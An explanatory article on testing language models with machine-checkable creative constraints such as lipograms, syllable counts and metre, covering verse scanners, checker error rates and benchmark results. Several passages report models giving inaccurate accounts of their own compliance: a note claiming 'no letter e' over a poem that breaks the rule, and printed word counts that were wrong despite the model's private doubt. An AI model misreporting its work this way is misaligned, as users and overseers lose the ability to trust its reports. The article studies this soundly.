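# Testing language models with checkable creative constraints: verse, letter rules and what models say about their own compliance

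## What is a formally checkable creative constraint, and what can it test?

A formally checkable creative constraint is a rule about the form of a piece of writing that a computer program can test without any judgement of taste, such as "ten syllables in every line" or "no letter e anywhere". Researchers give such rules to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use a separate program to check whether the output follows them. Because this check gives a yes or no answer, researchers can also compare the result with the model's stated confidence that it kept the rule and any claim that it had checked its work.

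Formally, a constraint is a function *c*(*x*) that returns 1 if the text *x* meets a rule and 0 if it does not. A verifier is a program that computes this function by fixed rules, so the same text always gets the same verdict. Compliance means a verdict of 1, regardless of what the model or a reader thinks. A probe is one test item, made of a prompt, its constraints and their verifiers. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) built a benchmark (a standard set of test items) from 36 types of constraint. One sample probe asks for a short essay about renewable energy with no letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, with no word longer than eight characters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" in it. The ban on "e" rules out the words "renewable" and "energy" themselves. A separate verifier checks each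 of the four constraints.

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a text came to meeting the constraint. Vasileva's verifiers also compute a score between 0 and 1 for partial compliance. If the prompt asks for 50 words, a text of 48 words fails the constraint but scores about 0.96.

Much of what readers want from a poem cannot be expressed as a function of this kind. Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, separate hard constraints, which are concrete requirements on the contents of a text, from soft ones, such as writing in a certain style. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give "Write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with no clear standard. Two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer is funny without either being wrong. According to *Poller* (2026),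 poetry is poorly suited to automatic scoring because of its figurative language, rhythm and imagery. A program can, however, check the part of rhythm that a metre fixes.

A pass therefore shows only that a text follows the rules that were checked. For example, the word "fog" repeated seventeen times, in lines of five, seven and five, would pass as a 5-7-5 poem with no letter "e".

### Syllables, letters and tokens

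A syllable is a unit of speech built around one vowel sound. "Pond" has one syllable and "splashing" has two. Stress is the prominence of one syllable over its neighbours. In the linguist Colin Gorrie's examples, ábacus, banána and disappéar, it falls on the first, second and third syllables respectively. Metre is the pattern of syllables, stresses, lengths or tones that a line of verse must fit. Gorrie (2025), in *How iambic pentameter really works*, describes a metre as a set of rules for whether a chunk of language is in or out, so a metre is also a yes-or-no function. Iambic pentameter, the most common metre of modern English verse, has five pairs of syllables, each weak then strong, as in Pope's line "Above, below, without, within, around". Ancient Greek metres depend instead on the length of vowels and on whether syllables end in consonants, and many Chinese metres depend on syllables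 and tones. Scansion is the marking of a line's syllables and their stresses or lengths to see whether the line fits the metre. It is harder to program than a letter search because English spelling is a poor guide to sound and poets vary the pattern.

Two words rhyme when they sound alike from the last stressed vowel onward, as "pool" and "cool" do. "Cough" and "bough" do not rhyme, though they share their last four letters. A lipogram is a text that leaves out a given letter; Georges Perec's French novel *La Disparition* (1969) runs to some 300 pages without an "e". In an acrostic, the first letters of the lines spell a word, so lines starting with "Frost", "Over" and "Grass" spell FOG. A verifier can check lipograms and acrostics from the written characters alone. Roush and colleagues chose the ban on "e" for their experiments because it is extremely easy to verify and the filter can apply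 it without error.

A language model reads and writes tokens rather than any of these units. Tokens are chunks of text, often parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, a 2020 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Roush and colleagues. A common word such as "the" is normally one token, while "splashing" may take two or more. The verifier can therefore read the "e" in "the" as a separate character, but the model doesn't receive it as a separate item in its input.

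### From the sonnet to the machine-checked instruction

Writers used such rules long before programs could check them. Ancient Greek authors wrote texts without the letter sigma, and every fixed verse form is a set of constraints. BnF's *L'Oulipo*, from the French national library, uses the sonnet and the alexandrine, the twelve-syllable line of French classical drama, as examples to explain the Oulipo. This "workshop of potential literature" is a group that the novelist Raymond Queneau and the mathematician François Le Lionnais started in 1960. Its writers and mathematicians devise new constraints and write with them, according to Lapprand, in *Ouvroir de literature potentielle (Oulipo) [Workshop of potential literature]*. In Drunken Boat's *Oulipo at 45*, Paul Fournel, then the group's president, compared an Oulipian structure to the sonnet, saying that the group proposes a constraint and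 a model of its use, while the talent belongs to whoever takes it up. A verifier relies on the same separation, since it tests only whether a text follows the structure.

The Oulipians never defined "constraint" rigorously. In *a definition (in 2000 words)*, Schiavetta tried to define it using only objective criteria. He left out how difficult or visible a rule is, because any threshold would be subjective, but he did require a constraint to leave a trace that readers can find in the finished text. Raymond Roussel wrote *Impressions d'Afrique* by a systematic procedure that nobody would know about without his posthumous revelations, so by Schiavetta's definition it is not a constrained text. Verifiers likewise can test only the finished text, not how it was written.

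In 2023 two groups of researchers produced the first widely used machine-checked tests of whether language models follow instructions. Yao, Chen and colleagues noted in *COLLIE* (July 2023) that many rules about text concern either a count or a position, and they wrote a small formal grammar for both. For example, count(text, word, "happy") ≤ 3 means that "happy" may appear at most three times, and pos(text, word, 3) = "happy" means that the third word must be "happy". "And" and "or" combine these into larger rules, and a parser checks the model's text against them and returns True or False.

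A grammar like this can also generate rules that nobody could meet. For example, no grammatical English sentence has exactly two words and starts with "The". Yao and colleagues therefore took their target values from real sentences and paragraphs in Wikipedia, news articles and out-of-copyright books, so each constraint has at least one natural solution. Their 2,080 test items cover 13 kinds of rule. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models they tried, met 50.9 per cent of the constraints on average. It always succeeded when asked to start a sentence with a given word, but only 40 to 60 per cent of the time when asked to end with one.

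IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues at Google released that November, has plainer rules of the sort an office might set: a word limit, a number of bullet points, no commas, a given closing phrase. It has 25 types of "verifiable instruction" spread over 541 prompts, with one or more in each. GPT-4 followed 83.6 per cent of the single instructions but got everything right on only 76.9 per cent of the prompts. The higher figure is a per-constraint pass rate, the share of single constraints met; the lower one is a strict pass rate, the share of probes in which every constraint is met. (Zhou and colleagues use "strict" in another sense, for a check on the response exactly as it arrived.)

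They acknowledge that few instructions are perfectly checkable. A model asked to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then make a simple comparison of characters fail. So they added a loose check, which also accepts a response if it passes after the program strips such marks or drops the first or last line. The loose check can wrongly accept a response, because a text that is too long may pass once a line is removed. A verifier applies the same test every time, but whether that test measures the right thing depends on the person who wrote it.

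COLLIE no longer separates the best models. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), GPT-5 scores 99.0 per cent on it, against 65.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-4.1. IFEval is still widely used; *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for instance, uses it to measure instruction following. Many later benchmarks are based on it, including *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which applies the method to prompts with images, in Chinese as well as English. But a high score on a fixed list of prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that, in a test of 46 models, subtle changes to IFEval-style prompts cut performance by up to 61.8 per cent.

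### One haiku, three measurements

Suppose a user asks for a haiku in lines of five, seven and five syllables, without the letter "e", and a model answers:

> An old pond at dusk
> A frog jumps into the pool
> Sound of its splashing

Under the poem the model adds a note: "5-7-5, no letter e".

All three lines have the right number of syllables. The poem breaks the letter rule once, in the word "the", which contains the only "e" among the poem's 55 letters. It meets one of the two constraints, so it fails the probe on the strict count. Changing "the" to "a" fixes the error without changing the syllable count, which also proves that the request had a solution.

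Neither verifier tests whether the poem is a haiku. Japanese haiku count morae, units of timing that are often shorter than a syllable (Ōsaka has three syllables and four morae), and traditionally include a season word and a "cutting word" that divides the poem. Many poets who write haiku in English ignore 5-7-5. The probe avoids the dispute by specifying syllables as its unit.

The note itself contains the letter "e" three times, so a verifier that checked the whole response would fail even the repaired poem. Vasileva therefore has models wrap the answer in tags and scores only the text between them.

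Verifiers check whether a model's poem meets the constraint. Researchers can also measure the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, but this takes many probes. Suppose the model gives a 95 per cent probability that its poem will pass. One failure does not refute that figure, because one poem in twenty should fail at that level of confidence. If the model gives the same figure for a hundred poems and only sixty pass, it is badly overconfident.

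Checkable constraints can also test whether what a model says about its work is true. The note is right about the syllables and wrong about the letters, and the verifiers that judged the poem can establish both. They could not verify a claim of checking, such as "I checked every letter", because it describes what the model did and, like Roussel's procedure, checking may leave no trace in the text. The model might have checked this poem and missed "the", or it might have checked nothing and still followed the letter rule in another poem. To find out whether the model checked, a researcher needs evidence of its working as well as its answer.

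The three measurements can give different results for a single response. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) includes an example in which a model had to write a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model printed a count after each sentence, and the first three counts were 12, 18 and 12. Those sentences, as OpenAI prints them, have 11, 19 and 20 words. The model had noted in its working that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate, but it printed the counts without any sign of that doubt.

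Setting compliance against claimed compliance gives four outcomes:

| | Model claims compliance | Model does not claim compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Text complies** | True assurance: "into a pool", with the note "no letter e" | Needless doubt or silence: "into a pool", with the note "an e may have slipped in", or no note |
| **Text does not comply** | False assurance: "into the pool", with the note "no letter e" | Admission or silence: "into the pool", with the note "line two breaks the letter rule", or no note |

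OpenAI sorts responses in the same way when it trains a model to write a separate report, or "confession", on how well it followed its instructions. In OpenAI's labels, "positive" means that the model confessed to a violation, so a false assurance of compliance is a "false negative". Requesting a report also removes most of the cases where the model says nothing about its compliance, which the right-hand column has to include in ordinary use.

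False assurance, in which a model's note says it kept a rule it broke, is the harmful outcome because a user who trusts the note has no reason to check the text. True assurance deserves less credit than it seems to, because a model that keeps the rule nine times in ten and always attaches the same note will be right nine times in ten without checking anything. A researcher learns more from whether the notes change when the text breaks the rule.

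### Why creative writing suits the purpose

A model may have stored the one right answer to a sum, but a 5-7-5 poem without an "e" can be written in an enormous number of ways, and no single stored text will satisfy every variant of the request. Recall still helps. The frog poem above draws heavily on Bashō's famous haiku, in which a frog jumps into an old pond with a sound of water, and a model could answer a bare request for a lipogram by reciting a page of a known one. Adding a topic or a second rule largely prevents this. New tests are also easy to make. For example, banning "o" instead of "e" would rule out seven of the frog poem's words.

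*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) reports that, across more than 1.1 million generated poems, 16 models kept returning to a small number of words, opening phrases and rhymes despite having substantial vocabularies and rhyming abilities. A rule that happens to forbid a stock phrase therefore tests whether a model can write without it, which an open request for a poem would not.

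Readers can also easily miss a broken rule in verse. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) describes the haiku as a suitable testbed because it combines formal constraints with creative freedom, but a reader thinking about the frog is unlikely to notice that "the" breaks the letter rule. Using another language model as the judge does not remove the problem, since Vasileva points out that such judges struggle with combined constraints in the same cases where the models under test fail most. In the frog poem, the letter rule also conflicts with good style. "The pool" is better English because it refers back to the pond in the first line, while "a pool" suggests a second body of water, so the version that passes is, if anything, slightly worse as a poem.

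## How does a program decide whether a line of verse scans?

A program that scans verse, or scanner, must first work out how a reader would say the line, because English spelling is a poor guide to sound. It then compares the line with the metre. Either step can go wrong, so a line that fails the check may be good verse that the scanner misread.

### From letters to stresses

Many programs that scan English verse start with the Carnegie Mellon Pronouncing Dictionary. The version documented in NLTK, a library of language-processing tools, has 127,069 words and lists "natural" as N AE1 CH ER0 AH0 L. Each group of characters stands for one sound. Only vowels carry a digit: 1 for main stress, 2 for secondary stress and 0 for no stress. The program counts the digits to get the number of syllables, so "natural" has three, with the stress on the first. About 6 per cent of the words have more than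 one pronunciation, and the program has to keep them all because a poet may use any of them.

Poems often contain names, old spellings and invented words that dictionaries don't list. Heuser, Falk and Anttila's *Prosodic 3* describes a scanner that passes such words to espeak, a free text-to-speech program, and uses the pronunciation it returns.

Every word has a stress when said on its own, but small grammatical words such as "to", "the" and "of" usually lose it in a sentence. A program that ignored this would mark "shall", "I", "thee" and "to" as stressed in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" and find no regular pattern. Prosodic lists "when" and "in" both with and without stress, and "the" only without. The scanner can then use whichever version suits the line.

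### Fitting a line to the template

Iambic pentameter has a template of ten positions, alternately weak and strong. To scan a line, the program marks each syllable as weak or strong. With two choices for each syllable, a line of *n* syllables has 2ⁿ logically possible scansions, or 1,024 for ten syllables, as Smith and Anttila (2025) point out in *Metrical Tension and Prose Cadence*. Prosodic scores these candidates by counting penalties. (Linguists call the underlying rules constraints, but a line may break several of them and still be metrical.)

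Smith and Anttila use five penalties. One applies to an unstressed syllable in a strong position and another to a stressed syllable in a weak position. A third is added if that stressed syllable belongs to a word of more than one syllable. The other two limit when two syllables may share a position. Shakespeare's "When forty winters shall besiege thy brow" incurs no penalties.

The program Prosodic finds stresses only on "-pare", "sum-" and "day" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The line therefore has two violations, because "I" and "to" are unstressed syllables in strong positions. This is still the only scansion Prosodic returns.

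"Now is the winter of our discontent" opens with a reversed foot, strong-weak where the template has weak-strong. On the plain template the line has three faults, with the stressed "Now" in a weak position and the unstressed "is" and "of" in strong ones. Smith and Anttila's rules reduce these to one by letting two grammatical words share a weak position without penalty. "Now" can then take a strong position, "is the" the next weak one and "win-" the next strong one, which leaves only "of" as a fault. A checker has to accept this opening as a form of the metre. Smith and Anttila cite a count in which more than 10 per cent of English iambic lines begin this way. At one line in ten, 77 per cent of sonnets would contain at least one such line.

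"To be, or not to be, that is the question" has eleven syllables, so the template must allow an extra syllable at the end. The linguist Bruce Hayes's *Software page* describes a program that learns metrical rules from Shakespeare's lines. The program's standard settings accept lines of ten syllables, or eleven if one is "extrametrical".

A naive checker, which accepts only ten syllables with a stress on every second one, rejects all three lines:

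| Line | Stressed syllables | Why the naive checker rejects it | Variation it should allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | 4, 8, 10 | No stress on 2 and 6 | Unstressed syllable in a strong position |
| Now is the winter of our discontent | 1, 4, 8, 10 | Stress on 1, none on 2 and 6 | Reversed first foot |
| To be, or not to be, that is the question | 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 | Eleven syllables; stress on 7, none on 8 | Extra final syllable; stressed one-syllable word in a weak position |

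A program could add a list of exceptions to its rule, as handbooks for poets do when they define the metre as five weak-strong feet with some permitted substitutions. *Iambic Pentameter as Chicken Sexing* argues that this is the wrong kind of rule. One handbook allows a reversed foot only after a pause, yet the first line of *Paradise Lost*, "Of man's first disobedience, and the fruit", reverses the foot "first dis-" with no pause before it. The essay argues instead for a rule from linguistics, under which a weak position may not hold the most stressed syllable of a word of more than one syllable. "First" has only one syllable, so Milton's line passes.

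Even this rule has exceptions beyond the familiar one for the start of a line. In Shakespeare's "To glean the broken ears after the man", the stressed "af-" falls in a weak position. According to the essay, poets allow this when the stressed syllable begins a new grammatical phrase, as it does here. A program cannot apply that exception without analysing the line's grammar. Used alone, the rule also accepts lines it should reject. "Stop, thief! Drop that old red bag, you great oaf" cannot break the rule because all ten of its words have one syllable.

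Changes in pronunciation cause further errors. Heuser and colleagues print their program's analysis of Shakespeare's Sonnet 106. The program classifies the poem as iambic pentameter overall but finds five feet in only ten of the 14 lines. In "I see their antique pen would have express'd", it puts the second syllable of "antique" in a strong position, which matches modern pronunciation, but Shakespeare's metre needs the stress on the first. It counts "Even" as two syllables where the line has room for one. It also misses the rhyme between "best" and "express'd" and classifies the poem as a sonnet but not a Shakespearean one.

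### Metrical uncertainty

Some lines have several defensible scansions. Heuser, Falk and Anttila's program *Prosodic* discards a candidate if another does at least as well on every penalty and better on at least one. *Metrical uncertainty* calls the remaining candidates viable scansions and defines a line's metrical uncertainty as the number of them. Usually, few of the 1,024 candidates remain. The program's package page shows an analysis of the 2,155 lines of Shakespeare's sonnets that leaves 7,277 scansions, or about 3.4 a line.

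"From fairest creatures we desire increase" has four possible scansions, because "desire" can have two or three syllables and "in-" can be stressed or unstressed. In Sonnet 5, the metre needs two syllables in "hours" but only one in "flowers", although the words rhyme. Prosodic allows one or two syllables for "hours" but prints only scansions that give "flowers" two, which makes that line one syllable too long.

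Anyone who turns such a scanner into a verifier has to decide which scansion counts. If the verifier uses only the best-scoring scansion, it will fail some lines that a reader could easily say in the metre. If it passes a line whenever any viable scansion fits, more ambiguous lines have more chances to pass. Smith and Anttila report 65 viable scansions for a fragment of a soap-making manual, "infusorial earth of various kinds, silex, etc.".

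Prose can also scan by accident. "The capillary rise or spread of water", from a book on geology, has one viable scansion and no penalties. It is a regular pentameter with an extra final syllable, like Hamlet's line, so a checker should pass it.

Uncertainty also varies with the kind of verse. *Metrical uncertainty* compares the sonnets with 2,800 lines of *Richard II* and finds that the more viable scansions a line has, the more likely it is to come from the play. A checker tuned on the sonnets would therefore probably be too strict for dramatic verse.

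### Metres in other languages

The difficulty of checking a metre depends largely on how much of it the spelling records. Sanskrit metres use heavy and light syllables instead of stresses. A syllable is heavy if its vowel is long or two or more consonants follow the vowel. Sanskrit spelling shows both vowel length and consonants, so a program can compute the pattern from the text and look it up in a list of metres. *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry* (Tiryaki, 2026) describes this kind of matching as one of the main methods for Sanskrit, Arabic and Persian.

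Ottoman court poetry also uses syllable weight. The original Arabic script recorded long vowels, but modern readers usually read the poems in the Latin alphabet that Turkey adopted in 1928, which mostly doesn't. In "bi-vefanun payı" ("at the feet of every ingrate"), the metre requires long, short, long, long, long, short, but the spelling doesn't show that "bi" is long and "ve" is short. Poets also took liberties that scholars call flaws, such as putting a short syllable in a long position and relying on the reader to lengthen its vowel. Spelling doesn't normally mark these flaws, and critics' tolerance for them varied with the period and the poet's standing. A yes-or-no rule for this verse must therefore specify which flaws to allow.

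Ancient Greek falls between the two. The letters eta and omega are always long and epsilon and omicron always short, but alpha, iota and upsilon can be either. *Stoicheia* (2026), a neural model that processes Greek letter by letter, labels the letters for scansion with a balanced accuracy of 89.74 per cent, a measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight. Written accents help little with the ancient metres, which depend on length. They help far more with modern Greek verse, which depends on stress, because modern spelling marks the stressed vowel in almost every word of more than one syllable.

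Russian verse also depends on stress, which ordinary Russian spelling doesn't show. Koziev (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Meter and Rhyme in Russian Generative and Human-Authored Poetry*, built a tool that leaves most function words unstressed and uses rules and a small neural network to place the stress in unknown words. Where a word has more than one accepted stress, the tool chooses the one that best fits the metre. Human readers do the same, but in a test of compliance this makes a pass more likely, because the tool adjusts the pronunciation to fit the metre it is testing for. The tool also makes the opposite error, and Koziev acknowledges that it will misjudge some correctly written poems.

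In Portuguese the main difficulty is counting the syllables. Calegario and Valença, in *Who Can Scan a Verse?*, give the example "Teus formosos quinze anos", which has eight syllables by the rules of grammar. In verse the end of "quinze" merges with the start of "anos", leaving seven. Syllables after the last stress don't count in Portuguese metre, so this is a six-syllable line.

Such merging is optional. In an earlier study, *Experimenting with Large Language Models for Poetic Scansion in Portuguese*, Valença and Calegario placed the line "a patinha de quem tem saudades" after a line of nine syllables. Aoidos, a rule-based Portuguese scanner, counted nine syllables in the second line too. When they lengthened the first line to ten, Aoidos split "sau-" into two syllables and counted ten in the second. A verifier for this verse has to check the whole stanza, because the correct count for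 one line depends on its neighbours.

### How accurate are scanners?

Researchers have built scanners from hand-written rules, from statistical and neural models trained on verse, and from general language models. The table gives the percentage of lines that each scanner got entirely right. The trained Portuguese scanner learned from scanned lines, while the Ottoman one learned from unscanned poems labelled with their metre. The prompted language models received only instructions and a few worked examples.

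| Source | Test | Rules | Trained scanner | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiryaki | 500 Ottoman lines in modern spelling | 26.8 | 77.6 (statistical) | 63.6 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Calegario and Valença | 500 Portuguese lines | Aoidos supplied the answers | 82.4 (GPT-4.1) | 25.8 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The two Portuguese figures understate the models' ability to scan, because an answer counted as right only if every syllable, stress mark and detail of notation matched Aoidos. On a score that measures only how well the syllable divisions match, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 86.8 per cent. Calegario and Valença also tried nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. None got a line entirely right, but this is weak evidence about how well such models can scan, since each was tested on only ten lines, and several failed because they used up their token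 allowance or departed from the notation.

The Ottoman result comes from a newer model and a different task, so the gap between 25.8 and 63.6 per cent doesn't measure progress. Tiryaki's reference answers also contain errors, and he accepted 95.5 per cent of the 200 lines he audited. Three language models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5, produced most of the answers from the scholarly spelling with the metre supplied. Much of the difficulty lies in the spelling. His scanner's score rises from 77.6 to 90.6 per cent when it is given the scholarly text. Naming the metre of a whole poem is far easier, and both his scanner and Claude Opus 5.5 did it correctly for 99.9 per cent of poems.

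In Galician, a language close to Portuguese, a trained model also scanned verse more accurately than a prompted one. Ruiz Fabo, Alonso and colleagues, in *Automatic Metrical Scansion of Poetry in a Low-Resource Setting*, tested scanners on 800 nineteenth-century lines. ByT5, a small model that reads individual bytes instead of tokens, did best after training, with the right stress pattern in 93.5 per cent of lines. Their rule-based scanner got 89.9 per cent right, and GPT-5.2, prompted with 20 worked examples, got 68.1 per cent. The rule-based scanner did better than ByT5 on rare cases. In the 32 lines where two vowels that normally merge stay apart, it was right 78 per cent of the time and ByT5 36 per cent. Two human annotators agreed on 98.6 per cent of the stress patterns, and most of their disagreements were mistakes by one of them.

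High scores often depend on a narrow range of verse. According to Ruiz Fabo and colleagues, the Spanish scanner Rantanplan gets 95 per cent of lines right in a collection of classical sonnets but 65 per cent in one with mixed metres. A neural scanner for Czech, trained on about 59,000 poems, scores above 99 per cent.

In *TrochAIc*, Glaser (2025) used Prosodic to scan more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century English pentameter and trained the language model T5 on the results. T5 reproduced 96 per cent of the stress patterns in 1,000 test lines. Prosodic also supplied the test answers, so this figure largely measures agreement with that program. Glaser also compared T5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, using a hand-corrected Prosodic scansion as the reference. T5 matched the reference metre in 11 lines and Claude in six. A verifier has to judge individual lines, and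 Glaser advises against using T5 to study them.

Some published accuracy figures count syllables instead of lines, which makes them higher. Calegario and Valença cite 86.78 per cent of syllables correct for ZeuScansion, an English scanner. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten syllables of a line right only 24 per cent of the time. Scoring whole poems can also hide errors. *Shaer* (2026), a system that generates Arabic poems, uses a neural classifier to identify the metre of each verse and takes the most common answer as the metre of the poem, so a poem can count as correct even if some of its verses are in the wrong metre.

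### What checker errors do to a result

A scanner can misplace one stress and still correctly pass or fail a line, so its accuracy at scansion is not the same as its accuracy at judging lines. Because these tests use published verse, they measure how well scanners read lines that scan but provide little evidence of how often scanners reject lines that don't.

Suppose a checker judges 95 per cent of lines correctly, and a sonnet passes only if all 14 lines pass. If errors are independent, a flawless sonnet has a 49 per cent chance of passing (0.95¹⁴). At 76 per cent, the accuracy of the poetry-evaluation tool Erato, the chance is 2 per cent (0.76¹⁴). Real errors tend to cluster, because a scanner that misreads "flowers" will misread it every time. In the extreme case, where all of the 95 per cent checker's errors fall in one sonnet in twenty, 95 per cent of flawless sonnets would pass.

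A researcher who knows the checker's error rates can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of valid texts and *q* the share that the checker passes. Let *s* be the chance that a valid text passes and *t* the chance that an invalid one fails. The texts that pass are the valid ones that the checker accepts and the invalid ones that it misses:

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

Multiplying out gives *q* = *p*(*s* + *t* − 1) + 1 − *t*, and solving for *p* gives

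*p* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

The sonnet checker that is right on 95 per cent of lines has an *s* of 0.488. A sonnet with one bad line passes only if the checker misses that line and accepts the other 13, and the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95¹³, or 0.026. If every invalid sonnet has one bad line, *t* is 0.974. When 40 per cent of a model's sonnets pass, the formula gives 0.374 / 0.462, so about 81 per cent were actually valid, roughly twice the share that passed.

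A checker's errors can also inflate a score. Tiryaki built a detector for lines corrupted in copying and set it to wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean lines. It caught 42 per cent of the lines whose syllable weights had changed in simulated web copies. A checker with those rates would have an *s* of 0.95 and a *t* of 0.42. If it passed 80 per cent of a model's lines, the formula would put the share of valid lines at 0.22 / 0.37, or 59 per cent.

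The correction works only if *s* + *t* is greater than 1, since at exactly 1 the checker passes valid and invalid texts equally often. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the correction is useless in practice, because dividing by a small number magnifies any sampling error in *q*. An error of one percentage point in *q* becomes an error of about two points in *p* for the 95 per cent sonnet checker and about 68 points for the 76 per cent checker.

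The values of *s* and *t* must also come from verse similar to the verse being tested. Glaser found three unstressed syllables in a row in 41 per cent of the eighteenth-century lines, but in only 5 per cent of GPT-4o's blank verse. A scanner will probably misread fewer of GPT-4o's lines than of Pope's, so an *s* measured on Pope would be too low for GPT-4o and would make its corrected score too high.

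## How often does fluent verse break the rules it was asked to follow?

In a test of English verse, the best models broke the requested form in about half of their poems, yet expert readers tended to agree that the same models had followed it. Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026), in *POEMetric*, turned 203 published poems in seven fixed forms, mostly ballads and sonnets, into prompts that each gave the poem's form, metre, rhyme scheme and theme. Thirty models wrote a poem for every prompt, for a total of 6,090 poems.

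A program then looked up the stresses and rhymes in the Carnegie Mellon dictionary. It passed a poem if at least 70 per cent of the lines fitted the metre and at least 70 per cent of the rhymes fitted the scheme, with special tests for forms that repeat whole lines or words, such as the villanelle. Half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems passed, as did 47 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Li and colleagues describe these rates as relatively high.

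Fifty per cent is a rough figure. A sonnet can pass with four faulty lines out of 14, so the share of poems with no faults must be lower. But a program that takes its stresses from a dictionary will also reject some good lines.

Li and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the poems from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". The table gives its average scores for seven of the models.

| Model | Keeps the form | Keeps to the theme | Is a good poem |
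|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.26 | 4.99 | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.74 | 4.99 | 2.93 |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 4.95 | 2.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.41 | 4.98 | 2.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14 | 4.98 | 3.20 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.62 | 4.96 | 2.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.29 | 4.91 | 1.92 |

Gemini gave its own poems an average of 4.26 for form, although half of them failed the program's check. Seven human experts, who read a much smaller sample, gave Gemini's poems 4.10, so the high score was not just Gemini's bias toward its own poems. A judge can reasonably "agree" that a poem with a few bad lines follows its form, but the program has to pass or fail the whole poem. The average score is therefore a poor measure of how many poems complied.

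All seven models kept to the theme almost perfectly, so a reader who checks only the theme will find little wrong. Gemini judged DeepSeek-R1's poems the best, but the model came fifth for form. Some of the weaker models defaulted to the more common ABAB rhyme scheme when asked for ballads in ABCB, in which only the second and fourth lines rhyme.

### How human poets compare

In Li and colleagues' study, the human-written poems scored 4.22 for overall quality, a full point above DeepSeek-R1's. Gemini recognised 80 of the 203 human poems, which may have raised their scores. But the experts recognised only one of the 13 they read, and they also preferred the human work, scoring it 3.46 against 2.40 for DeepSeek-R1.

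The test cannot show whether people keep a form more reliably than models do, because all 203 human poems in the comparison had already passed a check of form. Li and colleagues started with 1,309 poems and used a program to keep only those with a regular pattern. The 1,106 rejected poems do not count as failures either, because nobody had given those poets a specification to meet.

Koziev used a less selective human sample, about 18 million Russian poems that amateurs had posted online. His scansion program scored each line from 0 to 1 for how well it kept to a metre. It scored 78.5 per cent of lines above 0.7, but only 9.1 per cent of poems had every line above that mark. Part of the shortfall arises because the program handles some genres badly. Even so, an ordinary human poet may not pass a strict check on a whole poem.

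### Verse that is too regular

A model can also depart from human practice without breaking any rule. Glaser compared GPT-4o's pentameter with more than 100,000 eighteenth-century lines and found it too regular rather than wrong. For example, GPT-4o's blank verse rarely contains runs of three unstressed syllables, which are common in the older lines.

Poets differ in how closely they follow the template. Glaser cites hand counts by the metrist Marina Tarlinskaja of how often poets stress the second, fourth, sixth and eighth syllables. The average is 84 per cent for Pope, 72 for Robert Frost and 70 for Donne, compared with 41 for ten-syllable stretches of prose. According to Glaser, GPT-4o's verse is far more regular than anything in historical practice, especially in the first two syllables.

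All those regular lines pass a check for iambic pentameter. A high pass rate may therefore mean that a model can handle the metre, or only that it writes the safest lines the metre allows. Checking each line separately cannot distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to compare the whole body of verse with human verse, as Glaser did.

A line can be good pentameter and still break an instruction to vary the metre. A reversed foot produces the sequence strong-weak-weak-strong, which appears in about 30 per cent of lines in eighteenth-century blank verse. When Glaser asked GPT-4o for this kind of variation, the sequence became rarer. Glaser also complains that language models keep rhyming after users ask them not to.

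His experiment with a different model suggests that the habit can be trained away. He fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from *Paradise Lost*. It then varied the position of its pauses and ran sentences past the ends of lines, while still keeping to ten syllables per line. When the same model was only told to write as Milton, without this training, it kept dividing its lines after the fourth syllable and ended every one with a pause.

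Models also make safe choices of words and rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton, whose survey of 1.1 million poems did not measure form, print two models' answers to the same request for a haiku about incarceration. One began "Cold stone walls confine" and the other, from a different company, began "Cold steel walls confine". Both poems have lines of five, seven and five syllables. Across the survey, the most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs made up between 31 and 50 per cent of each model's rhymes, compared with 12 per cent in a set of 1,442 human poems. This kind of concentration tends to rise with sample size, and the human set was small, so the true difference is probably smaller.

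Newer models show similar patterns. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) compares the share of each poem made up of spaces. This share varies widely among human poems, while most models' poems cluster at higher values, with GPT-5.2's furthest from the human ones. Here instructions did help make the model's poems harder to tell from human ones. A program that sorts human from machine verse scored 96 out of 100 on GPT-5.2's ordinary poems, and between 79 and 85 when the prompt included guidance on form.

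### Chinese and Arabic metres

Tests in other languages show that a model may follow one rule almost perfectly and break another in the same poem. Classical Chinese regulated verse fixes the number of lines, the number of characters per line, the rhymes and the tone pattern. *Jiuge-Tuiqiao* (2026) describes a system built for this verse and tests it on 80 requests. Every poem had the right length and rhymes. At least 91 per cent of individual lines had a correct tone pattern, but the pattern was correct throughout the poem in only 50 to 65 per cent of four-line poems and 15 to 25 per cent of eight-line ones.

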